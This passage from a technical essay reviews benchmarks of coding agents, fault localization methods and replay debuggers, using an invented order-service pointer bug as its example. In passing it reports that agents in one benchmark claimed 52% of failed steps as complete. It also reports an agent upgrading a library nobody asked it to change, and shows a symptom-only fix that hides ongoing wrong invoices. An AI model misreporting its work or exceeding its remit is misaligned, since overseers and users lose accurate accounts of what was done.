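| Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues | 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with 2 to 4 hours per step | Yes, in most tasks | 9 | Claude Opus 5.5 does best, with 18.5% of whole-task attempts and 56.8% of steps |
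| SWE-CI, by Chen and colleagues | 100 tasks of up to 20 rounds | Yes, every round | 20 | Two Claude Opus models avoid regressions in over half of tasks; most models do so in under a quarter |

In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints, all tests of the new requirements at 28.1%, and all tests including the old ones at 14.8%. None of these scores measures the rate of delayed defects. The drop from 28.1% to 14.8% could come from the agent breaking something that used to work, or from a mistake at an earlier checkpoint that failed a hidden test without the agent being told. In a real project with the same tests, somebody would have seen that earlier failure at once.

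In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 10 agents build 73 features in 2 to 10 stages without telling them whether they had passed the hidden tests. Success fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% for the finished feature. In 72.9% of the later stages that failed, the agent had inherited a defect from its own earlier work. Regressions affected only 3.3% of features whose new behaviour worked. The hidden tests caught many of the inherited defects promptly, but the agents did not see the results, so the study mainly measures how well agents recheck their own work. After a failed stage, they missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. This matters for defects that pass every test, because the agent's own rechecking may be the only check left.

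In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Inherited errors probably explain part of this gap. But if step three of a task is too hard for an agent, step four is likely to be too hard even with correct code to start from. Separating these two causes would require a comparison in which each step starts from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

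SWE-CI gives its agents much more feedback. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. If a change breaks an old test, the failure shows up in the next round, so the delay is short. The overall score for *N* rounds is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

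where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed after round *i*. It is negative if the code passes fewer tests than at the start. Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, which is meant to penalise early decisions that make later work harder. But agents tend to meet the easy requirements first, so progress would slow in later rounds even if the early code were excellent.

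### When working code is hard to build on

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested for delayed trouble more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had an agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on the agent-written version and on the original human code. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and higher in three. The size of the gap varied a lot.

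Standard complexity measures of the first version did not predict when only the agent-written code would lead to failure. Changes in input checks and error handling did, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code substitutes an empty one. Both versions pass the current tests, and the difference matters only when someone builds on the code. A language model judge linked such a difference to the failing test in 20.6% of the cases examined, so most failures remain unexplained. Developers who worked with the human version wrote the follow-up tests, which may have given that version a small advantage.

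SlopCodeBench gives another reason to treat tangled code and wrong code as separate problems. Its "erosion" score weights each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its length, and reports the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Agent code averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-run repositories, and erosion rose in 77% of agent runs. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid sloppy patterns, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The difference was only 11 checkpoints, so the instruction may not have done any harm, but the tidier code was not more correct.

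### Passing the tests and passing a review

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared test results with a full review of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of those had a fault in its core functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission ready to merge.

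The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and uses real maintainers. Four of them reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had merged. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do better.

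Reviewers rejected some passing changes for broken functionality or damage to other code, but they rejected others for style, which doesn't cause failures later. The rejections therefore don't show that half of all passing changes contain a hidden defect. Reviewers can also approve a change that fails later, and because METR did not follow the code after the review, neither study measures how many such defects got through. The studies do show that passing the tests is a weak standard for accepting agent code. This is also a concern for training, where developers use test results as rewards.

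### What more tests can and cannot add

More tests would help with many of these defects, provided that they add a missing trigger, a missing check or a longer run.

A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. For the order service, the rule could be that every invoice shows the address from its own order, whatever the sequence of orders and the gaps between them. At the rates assumed earlier, where 2% of orders lead to a wrong read, about 150 orders would give a 95% chance of catching the defect. A test that looked only for crashes would need about 30,000. Most of the effort goes into working out the right rule and a realistic way to generate orders, with different customers and overlapping requests.

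Fuzzing requires less thought about expected results because a fuzzer usually checks for crashes, but it needs machines that run continuously. Reaching new parts of a program also takes engineering work, as it does for Syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel. In the order service, a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would miss nearly all the wrong reads.

A soak test keeps a program under load for hours or days to expose slow deterioration. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, ran four AI-generated applications for 50 hours each. All four used more and more memory, responded more slowly and became less stable. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) also found memory growth in most of the combinations of application and programming language it tested. This isn't good evidence that agents are especially prone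 to the problem, because some human-written programs did as badly or worse, although they were not exact equivalents.

Soak tests work best when somebody watches the trend instead of waiting for a crash. A server with 2 GB of spare memory that leaks 10 MB an hour will run for more than eight days before it fails. After 50 hours it is still working, but the missing 500 MB should be obvious on a graph. A team can't hold up every small change for two days, so it will probably test changes in batches. If memory use then grows, the team knows there is a defect but not which change introduced it.

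Extra tests can also miss a mistake when the agent that made it writes them. In Multi-step SWE, agents often misread a specification and then wrote tests that contained the same misreading. They reported 52% of their failed steps as complete, without mentioning any problem. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent. For example, one agent upgraded a library that nobody had asked it to touch, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid it. The shop could likewise send the same stream of closely spaced orders to the old and new versions of its service and compare the invoices, without anyone having to think of buffer reuse in advance.

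Extra tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change rather than every correct solution. A test that required a separate copy of the address would reject a version of the order service that safely kept each buffer until its invoice had printed.

A missing requirement is the hardest gap to fill because somebody has to think of it first. Prompting agents to look for unstated problems raised Claude Opus 5's score on Foresight-SWE by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular code-review instructions for agents did not raise the score.

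## From a crash or failing test to a suspect line

Once a program has crashed, somebody at least knows that something is wrong. The search for the faulty code usually starts with the stack trace, a list of the function calls that were active at the moment of the crash. Whenever one function calls another, the program stores a frame, which holds the new function's working data and the place to go back to afterwards. When that function returns, the program discards its frame. The trace lists the frames that remain, with the most recent first. A crash in the order service might leave this one:

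```
1  format_address     invoice_format.cpp:88
2  print_invoice      invoice_job.cpp:41
3  run_invoice_job    invoice_job.cpp:17
4  worker_main        worker.cpp:9
```

The agent's line is in another function, `accept_order`, which stored the pointer and returned before the invoice job began. A stack trace shows only calls that have not yet returned, so `accept_order` can't appear in the trace from the crash.

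### How often the fix is in the trace

In *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (2010), Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj studied 3,940 fixed bug reports for Eclipse, a Java programming environment. Each report contained a stack trace and could be linked to the code change that fixed the bug. In 2,321 cases (59%), the developers had changed a function in the trace. Of those fixes, 40% were in the first frame, 80% were within the first six and close to 90% were within the first ten. The median trace had 25 frames, so an engineer can usually ignore most of it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) describes a simple ranking method that gives the function in frame *k* a score of 1/*k*. In the order service, `format_address` would score 1, `print_invoice` would score 0.5, and `accept_order` would get no score.

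Two studies of Firefox found the fix outside the stack trace about as often as the previous study did, or more often. *CrashLocator* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined 51 crash-causing defects in three test versions of Firefox 4 and found 31 of them in functions on the stack. *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used an earlier sample and found 50 of 103 defects in such functions. All three studies count where developers made a change. Some of those changes may fix only the symptom in the crashing function, so the share of defects that lie in the trace may be lower.

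Both Firefox studies tried to recover the missing functions by searching the source code for functions that those in the trace could have called, and adding them to the list of suspects. In the Firefox 3.6 data of Gong and colleagues, one step of this raised the number of defects covered from 32 to 40 out of 61, but it also raised the number of functions to consider from 36 to more than 600. CrashLocator deals with this by ranking the suspects, favouring functions that recur in crashes of the same kind and lie close to the crash. It ranked a faulty function first for 50.6% of defects and in the top ten for 67.5%.

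This wouldn't help in the order service. The invoice job never calls `accept_order`, and the two share only the stored order, so no chain of calls leads from the trace to the agent's line.

Sorting crash reports into groups can hide the connection further. Wu and colleagues explain that reporting systems group crashes by the function at the top of the stack, assuming that crashes from one defect share that function or have similar stacks. The shop would have one group of crashes in the invoice formatter and, weeks later, another in the program that produces monthly statements, with no mention of the order code in either.

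### When the symptom is in another service

A stack trace normally covers a single process. If the order service and the invoice job run on different machines, engineers need the logs, which are the time-stamped messages each program writes as it runs. Distributed tracing links such records. The first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, and each later service attaches that identifier to its record of what it did and how long it took. An engineer can then follow one order from the website to the printed invoice and see which step failed first.

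The method works well when the error and the failure it causes occur in the same request. In the shop, the trace would show that the order service accepted the order and the invoice job crashed on it, which narrows the search to two programs. But the overwriting happened during another customer's request, which has a different identifier. To find it, an engineer would have to search for other requests that used the same process at about the same time, as GitHub's engineers did with their session logs. The monthly statement program's failure is even harder to trace, because its trace begins with a read from the database, and nothing links that read to the original order unless the shop stored the order's identifier with the address.

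Even when the logs contain the cause of a failure, finding it takes time. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) examines integration tests, which run several components together. In a survey of 6,059 Google developers, diagnosing failures of these tests was among the five most frequent complaints. Failing tests had a median of 16 log files and 2,801 log lines. The log that developers see first often contains only a generic error, such as a timeout from one component waiting for another that had failed.

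Google's Auto-Diagnose merges the logs of all components in time order and passes them to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt includes an instruction not to draw conclusions about a component whose log lines are missing. Three experienced engineers checked the tool's output on 71 real failures and judged it correct on 64 (90%). They accepted a diagnosis if its conclusion, or any log line it cited, gave accurate context for the cause, which is an easier standard than naming the faulty line of code. In the other seven cases, the test infrastructure had failed to save the logs of something that crashed.

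The user feedback is harder to interpret. Only 5.8% of 517 responses were "Not helpful", but 436 of them came from reviewers who clicked a button asking the author to fix the problem. The authors of the changes, who had to use the diagnosis, rated it helpful 51 times and unhelpful 30 times.

These tests are also a fairly favourable setting. They run in an isolated environment while a change is under review, so the delay is short and the team already knows which change to suspect. The method works only if some component logged an error, and most wrong reads in the order service don't cause one.

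### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

If engineers have a failing test, they can use spectrum-based fault localization, which gives high scores to the lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this. A widely used one is Ochiai:

$$\text{score} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F \times (f + p)}}$$

Here *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the line and no passing test does.

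Suppose the order service has a new suite of ten tests, each starting a fresh server. Nine send a single order and pass. Eight of those check things like prices and stock, and one prints an invoice. The tenth sends two orders close together, prints the invoice for the first, and fails because its address is wrong.

| Code | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
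| Server reuses a buffer | 1 | 0 | 1/√1 = 1.00 |
| Invoice job reads the address | 1 | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| Agent's line keeps the pointer | 1 | 9 | 1/√10 = 0.32 |

The faulty line gets the lowest score because all ten tests run it and it does no harm in nine of them. The code that reads the address, where the symptom appears, scores more than twice as high.

Adding ordinary tests makes this worse. With 90 more passing tests that place an order and print no invoice, the faulty line drops to 0.10 and the reader stays at 0.71. More failing tests of the same kind don't change the order either. When every failing test runs a line, *f* equals *F* and the formula reduces to

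$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{F}{F + p}}$$

so the ranking of such lines depends only on how many passing tests run them. A defect in code that every test runs can therefore never outrank the place where its damage shows, if fewer passing tests reach that place.

The code that reuses buffers gets the top score. Although this code is correct, it is the best clue in the table, because asking why reusing a buffer should matter soon leads an engineer to look for anything that still points into the buffer. An engineer who only checks the top-scoring line for a mistake will find none and move on.

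### Rankings on real defects and with real programmers

Much of the early evidence for these rankings came from artificial faults, such as those made by mutation tools. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) objected to this in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*. In their slides, they report that the results do not hold for real-world programs, partly because many of the reported differences between techniques were small or negligible. A formula that performs best on artificial faults may therefore not be the best choice for real ones.

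More recently, *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Ochiai on 809 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 15.7% of cases and in the top five in 62.7%. These figures are probably low for bugs in general, because the researchers counted ties against Ochiai and chose bugs that lie inside an expression, such as a wrong operator.

In one of their examples, a function that converts numbers into probabilities should subtract the largest number from each number, but adds it instead. Small inputs still give the right answer, while large ones overflow. Every test runs the same lines in the same order, so no formula based on which lines ran can distinguish the faulty line from its neighbours. In 185 of the 809 programs, the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines the tests covered.

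It is also unclear how much a good ranking helps its reader. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, questioned whether developers who see a faulty statement in isolation will understand it and be able to fix it. *Automated Debugging* (2021), a notice from the ISSTA testing conference, summarizes their two user studies as showing that several assumptions behind the techniques did not hold in practice. Still, Gong and colleagues cite the same work as showing that experts debugged faster with the ranked lists. The studies involved only students and two bugs in small programs, so they give little idea of the size of any effect.

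The assumption looks doubtful for the order service. `order.address = request.address;` is an ordinary assignment, and many correct programs contain similar ones. A programmer who saw it at the top of a list but knew nothing about the buffers would have no reason to object to it.

### What language models add

A language model can use information about what the code is supposed to do, which coverage lacks. Yang and colleagues built SemLoc to make this information checkable. The model receives a function, its tests and the error messages, and writes properties that should hold at particular points, for example that no value is positive after a certain line. SemLoc inserts these as runtime checks and reruns the tests. It then applies the Ochiai formula to the checks that fail instead of the lines that run. Finally, it has the model patch suspected lines and reruns the tests to see whether they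 all pass.

| Method | Faulty line ranked first, 809 bugs |
|---|---|
| Ochiai on line coverage | 15.7% |
| Language model that sees only the function | 50.0% |
| SemLoc | 81.4% |
| Language model with the same inputs as SemLoc, asked one question | 82.0% |

The last two rows don't differ significantly, so the more elaborate method did not make the first answer more accurate. Most of the gain came from showing the model the tests and the errors. SemLoc adds a way to decide which answers to trust. For 68.4% of its first answers, it had a patch at that line that passed every test, and 93.6% of those answers were right. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 84.1% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the four models, confidence was about as reliable as a passing patch.

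SemLoc starts from a function that somebody already suspects. In this dataset, that function always contains the defect and averages 35.5 lines, so most of the distance between defect and failure is removed before the method begins. The researchers also left out 235 of 1,044 candidate bugs because a failing test crashed on the faulty line, so the stack trace would already identify that line. In the order service, a check on the address just after the agent's line would pass even in the failing test, because the server has not overwritten the buffer yet.

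*CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) uses a written bug report to search a whole repository for the code to edit, without running any of it. A model makes three decisions. It first chooses files, considering separately which component defines the behaviour, which code takes part in the failure, and where a correction belongs. It then reads short descriptions of the functions and classes in those files and picks where to look more closely, including whether to fetch a function's callers or the functions it calls. After ordinary software retrieves that code, the model ranks the places to edit.

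CuraLoc with GPT-5.2 ranked the right code first on 59.3% of 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench issues. LocAgent, which explores the repository step by step, did so on 53.8% and used about ten times as many tokens. The first guess counts only if it covers every function or class that the developers changed. They changed a single function or class in only 335 of the tasks, so CuraLoc was right on about 80% of the tasks where one guess could succeed.

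The instruction to think about where a correction belongs, and not just which code is relevant, is close to an instruction to distinguish a defect from its symptom. When Warrier and colleagues replaced that instruction with guidance about relevance, first-guess accuracy on a smaller benchmark fell from 67.2% to 63.1%. The drop is about 11 tasks in a single run, so it could be partly chance.

Neither method shows the model how a value changes while the program runs. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses print statements to show these changes. One agent inserts the statements, a second reads the output and diagnoses the failure, and a third edits the code, for up to five attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceCoder solved 89.0% of a set of function-writing tasks, and 78.5% without the print statements. On a benchmark of class-writing tasks, it solved 82%, compared with 61% for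 the best other method. Models given only pass or fail results could break code that had worked or alternate between wrong versions.

This is direct evidence about mistakes in model-written code, though the programs are tiny compared with a real service. A repair counts as successful if it passes the same tests that guided it, even if it leaves a defect behind.

A print statement after the agent's line would show the right address, and another in the invoice job would show the wrong address, even though no code that handles this order had changed it in between. That suggests something else is writing to the same memory. To find out what, an engineer would need a complete recording of the run or a tool that watches memory.

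### Agents that reach the right code and still fail

Better localization helps only with failures that poor localization causes. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce TRAJEVAL, which compares an agent's trajectory with the developers' own fix to check whether the agent opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them. They applied it to 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three agent frameworks. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% to 69% of the five stronger models' failed attempts in the SWE-Agent and OpenHands frameworks had edited at least half of the functions that needed changing.

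An experiment in the same work gives a rough idea of how much a hint about location helps. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers' fix had changed, the software told it that the file was relevant. Its success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points from 66.0%. The gain was modest, but the hint was weak, because it only confirmed files that the agent had already found and did not mention a function or a line.

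Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 40% of them, the agent had made progress at the right place and then overwritten or abandoned that progress. In five cases, it had written exactly the developers' fix and later undone it, and all five intermediate versions passed the full tests. A fault localization tool can't help with this kind of failure because the problem lies in the agent's own steps.

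The result depends on the benchmark, however. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, GPT-5 had reached and edited the right functions in only 31.2% of its failures. In another 41.3%, it had opened the right files but missed the relevant functions. Tasks in both benchmarks start with a written description of the problem, and neither benchmark selects for defects far from their symptoms. Finding the defect is probably a larger part of the difficulty when a failure appears weeks later in another program.

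### How crash feedback can reward a symptom fix

An agent that receives a crash report needs some way to tell when it has finished, and the easiest thing to check is that the crash has stopped. Suppose the large shop, with a million orders a day, gives its agent the stack trace and asks for a repair. The agent goes to the code in the trace and makes the invoice job catch the exception and continue:

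```cpp
try {
    print_invoice(order);
} catch (const FormatError& error) {
    log_warning("invoice skipped");
}
```

At the rates assumed earlier, the results would be:

| Change | Crashes per day | Wrong addresses printed per day | Invoices missing per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 19,900 | 100 |
| Catch the exception and continue | 0 | 19,900 | 100 |
| Copy the address again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

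Both repairs stop the crashes. The first is easier to find because it changes only code listed in the trace and requires no knowledge of the buffers. A person or automated system that judges repairs only by whether the crash stops has no reason to prefer the one that works. With the first repair, the shop also loses its only warning about the other 19,900 invoices.

When the model's first guess in the SemLoc experiments was the wrong line, it could still write a patch there that passed every test 19.9% of the time. More than half of these patches were within one line of the defect, and many were therefore near misses rather than symptom fixes far downstream. But Yang and colleagues also found that patching a later assignment can often compensate for a wrong value that reaches it. Only 51.7% of the passing patches that came from checks on a newly assigned variable were at the faulty line.

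Good tests can expose such a patch. In one of their cases, a charting method crashed when there was no tooltip to display, because an earlier condition did not exclude that situation. GPT-5.5 first located the fault at the line that crashed. Its patch there created a tooltip if none existed, which broke four tests that had been passing. A patch to the earlier condition passed all the tests.

A team that starts from a customer's crash report may not have thorough tests. In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) found that automated repair tools took longer and produced fewer correct patches with tests from users than with tests from developers. Benchmarks that supply the developers' tests may therefore make automated repair look more dependable than it would be in practice.

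Catching an exception is sometimes the right choice. If one address really is unreadable, skipping that invoice is better than stopping all the others, and a temporary handler can keep a service running while engineers look for the defect. The handler should save the order number and the unreadable bytes as evidence, and raise an alarm when invoices go missing. A warning that only appears in a log is easy to overlook, as happened with the safety guard in Wu's assistant that kept eight broken scripts running.

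The shop could also keep the case open until both the crashes and the wrong addresses have stopped. To check this, it would need the addresses that customers originally typed, since the customer database now contains some wrong ones.

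## Recording a run and working backwards from the failure

Print statements in the order service don't show what happened to the address between the agent's line and the invoice job. An engineer could add more and run the service again, but the next run might not fail, and if it did, the buffer might be somewhere else in memory. A record-and-replay debugger avoids this problem by saving one failing run in enough detail to repeat it exactly, as often as the engineer likes. The engineer can then start at the crash and search backwards.

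### What rr records

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free Linux debugger that began at Mozilla. rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. If a program starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs, nearly every instruction gives the same result again. So rr saves only what enters the program from outside and the few events whose timing can vary, and the processor recomputes the rest during replay.

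Most of a program's input comes through system calls, which are requests to the operating system for things like a file's contents, a network message or the time. rr saves each call's result and any memory the call changed. During replay, it puts the saved results into the same places in memory instead of opening files or receiving messages. It also saves the timing of signals, which are interruptions that can arrive at any moment, and of switches between threads, the parts of a program that can run side by side. To stop two threads from changing the same memory at once, rr runs only one thread at a time.

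A signal or thread switch has to happen at the same instruction in the replay as in the recording, so rr needs a precise measure of the program's progress. Processors have counters that could measure this, but most give different totals each time the same code runs. For example, an instruction that triggers a page fault, because the memory it needs isn't ready, restarts and is counted twice. O'Callahan and colleagues found only one reliable counter on the Intel chips of the time, which counts completed conditional branches. rr combines that count with the contents of the processor's registers to identify a point in the run. Two different points could share both, but code where this happens is very rare.

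The replay then matches the original run down to the memory addresses. If the order service's buffer was at a certain address when the program crashed, it will be at that address in every replay.

### What recording costs

O'Callahan and colleagues timed five workloads on a four-core laptop. A value of 1 means the program took as long as it does without rr.

| Workload | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
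| Copying 15,200 files | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Firefox tests of HTML forms | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Network test of Samba, a file server | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Compiling a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85 | 11.93 |

Four of the five workloads slow down by less than a factor of two under rr, which is fine for a test run. Compiling slows down more because it normally uses all the cores and rr restricts it to one. That restriction alone makes it 3.36 times slower. Compiling also starts 2,430 mostly short-lived processes, which rr handles inefficiently. A busy server with many threads could slow down in the same way.

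In *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures*, Navarro Leija and Jeffrey (2019) tried to keep the Servo browser's threads running in parallel by recording only the order of the messages between them. They called the results disappointing. Some tests became more consistent, but others timed out, and the system was very slow.

rr's hardware requirements have eased only a little since 2017, by which time an attempt to move it to ARM processors had failed. Karellen's *MCP Server for rr Reverse Debugging*, a tool that connects rr to coding agents, lists Linux on x86-64 processors as the requirement and ARM support as experimental. Karellen also warns that rr doesn't work in most containers or virtual machines, because they usually block access to the processor's counters. This is a problem for coding agents, which often work inside containers. Undo, a commercial recorder,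 doesn't need the counters because it adds its own counting code to the program as it runs.

### Two steps back to the agent's line

A watchpoint stops a program when it writes to a chosen memory location. Used in reverse, it finds the most recent write before the current moment. Processors can't run backwards, so the debugger restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state, and replays forwards from there, noting each write to the location. It then returns to the last one. rr can usually create a checkpoint in under ten milliseconds.

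Suppose the shop has recorded a run in which `format_address` crashed. The engineer can watch both the bytes the function tried to read and the pointer it followed to reach them.

| Question | What the engineer watches | Where the reverse run stops |
|---|---|---|
| What put these bytes here? | The bytes in the buffer | The server stores a newer request |
| What was here before? | The same bytes, once more | The server stores the original order, with the right address |
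| Why does this order point here? | `order.address` itself | The agent's line in `accept_order` |

At the first stop, the server is only reusing its own memory, as it does all day without harm. This reuse turned the right address into garbage, but it isn't the bug. We then have to trace the pointer instead of the bytes, which leads to `accept_order`, a function missing from the stack trace. This works no matter how many functions ran in between.

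The recording now contains a complete explanation of the crash. The order kept a pointer to the buffer, the server refilled the buffer, and the invoice job then read it. As with GitHub's session bug, removing any one of the three would have prevented the failure. To identify the first as the mistake, somebody has to know that the server can reuse a request's memory once the request is over. That rule may be written in a comment or known only to a colleague. A replay can't reveal it, because the program would execute the same instructions whether it was breaking this rule or following a different one.

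*OmniLink* (2026) checks logs of concurrent systems, in which several operations overlap, against a written specification of how the systems should behave. Its developers also record each run with rr. When a log violates the specification, they replay that run and stop at the operation in question, where they can examine variables that the log left out. This helps them locate the problem.

A recording does not detect errors without such a check. Wrong reads that raise no alarm would replay just as accurately, but nobody would know to look at them. Attribution also takes another step, because the recording includes neither the line's history nor the session in which the agent wrote it.

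### Keeping only the steps that mattered

With watchpoints, the engineer has to decide what to check at each step. Dynamic slicing starts from one value at one moment in a run and keeps only the steps that influenced it. A step stays in the slice if it wrote something that a later step in the slice read, or if it made a decision, such as the outcome of an `if`, that caused a later step in the slice to run. Pernosco, a commercial debugger from two of rr's developers, lets an engineer select a value in an rr recording and trace it back in a similar way.

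The slice for the unreadable address contains both the server's write and the agent's line, because reading through a pointer depends on the pointer as well as the bytes it points to. It leaves out the code for prices and stock. The passing tests that pushed the agent's line down the Ochiai ranking don't affect a slice, which uses only the failing run. But a slice doesn't rank its steps, and this one would also include the code that received the second customer's request.

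To compute a slice exactly, a tool needs a record of every read and write, including those inside libraries, but recording all of them adds a lot of overhead. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RecovSlicing, a tool for Java programs that records only the application's own code and uses a language model to infer what the libraries did. Suppose a program puts a text object in a list, adds a character to the object, and later reads the text through the list. The recording includes the calls that add the character and read the text, but not the change inside the library that connects them.

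RecovSlicing first has the model reconstruct the list's internal structure. To guide the model, it generates a tiny program with a similar list and records its full run. The model then looks for other names that refer to the same object. Finally, RecovSlicing goes backwards through the recorded steps to find the one that last changed the value.

On 7,365 synthetic test programs, RecovSlicing found the right step 80.3% of the time, while the best competing tool was right in 39.0% of its answers. RecovSlicing reached 93.9% with simple operations but only 68.5% when the programs used several names for one object. This weakness is worrying for bugs like the one in the order service, where an order and the server refer to the same memory.

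Pei and colleagues also tested whether better slices lead to the defect. They added RecovSlicing to Tregression, a 2019 tool for tracing regressions. They call Tregression a debugging agent, but it isn't a language model. It runs the same test on an older, working version of the program and on the broken one, matches up the steps of the two runs, and looks for differences. The search succeeds if it produces a path from the visible failure back to the defect.

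Tregression succeeded on 73% of 489 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 835 real Java bugs. Adding RecovSlicing raised that to 89%, a large gain of roughly 78 bugs. Pei and colleagues left out the rest of the collection because Tregression can't collect long traces. The runs they included averaged about 7,800 steps, which a server can execute in a fraction of a second.

The older version provides the example of correct behaviour that a single recording lacks. If the shop sent the same orders to both versions of its service, the address text would match at first, since the copy and the pointer both lead to "14 Mill Lane", and would differ only after the server reused the buffer. Tracing back from that difference would show that the old version gets the address from `copy_text` and the new one gets it through a pointer into the buffer, which is what the agent changed. The comparison can't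 help with a mistake that has been in the code from the start.

### Giving agents a replay debugger

Coding agents can now run these searches themselves, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. *rr-mcp* gives an agent 48 commands for working with rr recordings. In its example session, part of Firefox has crashed on a null pointer to a widget. The agent sets a watchpoint on the pointer, runs backwards, and stops in the function that destroyed the widget. It then saves its place and starts looking for what called that function.

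Undo's engineers doubt that agents need so many commands. In *Agentic Debugging*, Williamson, Grimwood and Barisione (2025) point out that users of an ordinary debugger have to remember which breakpoints are active and how commands affect each other. The engineers instead gave agents a small set of independent tools. An agent can inspect a value, jump to where it last changed, step backwards by a line or into or out of a call, and leave bookmarks so that a person can check the agent's account later.

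Undo (2026) released a product along these lines in June. It gives agents no breakpoints and no way to run forwards. According to Undo, agents set too many breakpoints and lost track, and they stepped forwards too much when they could. The product also starts a second agent to challenge the first one's conclusion, because agents tend to stop at the first plausible explanation. In the order service, the first plausible explanation would be that the server overwrote the buffer.

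These choices are not settled, even within Undo. *The MCP Server*, the manual for its Java product, lists breakpoints and forward stepping among the agent's tools. In the manual's worked example, a program fails because one thread changes a list while another is reading it, and the exception appears in the thread that was reading. A script sets a watchpoint on the counter that Java increments whenever the list changes, then runs the recording backwards until it reaches the point where the other thread is removing an item.

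Undo's main product can also show whether a pointer is still valid and when the program freed the memory behind it. This would be enough to diagnose many stale pointers, but it would be misleading in the order service. The server refills the buffer without ever freeing it, so the pointer still leads to valid memory. An agent that concluded the pointer was fine would have to return to the question of who owns the buffer.

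### Do recordings help agents find defects?

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives an agent the same bugs twice, once with an ordinary debugger and once with a replay debugger. The existing tests come from companies that sell replay tools, and none of them describes giving an ordinary debugger to the agents that had no recording. The comparison shouldn't be hard to set up, since researchers already give agents ordinary debuggers. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes several such systems, including AutoSD, which forms a hypothesis about a bug and tests it in the debugger.

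The bug in Barisione's *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash* closely resembles the one in the order service. GDB, a debugger, saved a pointer to a temporary object and crashed when a later command used the pointer after the object was gone. Claude Code and Codex both explained the crash on the first attempt when they had a recording of it.

| What the agent could use | Claude Code right first time | Codex right first time |
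|---|---|---|
| An Undo recording | 100% | 100% |
| Adding log messages, rebuilding and rerunning | 0% | 0% |
| Reading the source, with the exact commands that cause the crash | 20% | 25% |

In its first attempt without a recording, Claude Code treated only the symptom. Its fix checked whether the pointer's address looked like that of a temporary object and, if so, didn't save it. It found the right explanation on the fourth attempt, after several hints and at a cost of $7.96, compared with $1.21 with the recording. This is a striking result for a single bug, but Barisione works for Undo, chose the bug and doesn't say how many attempts each percentage is based on. The models date from 2025.

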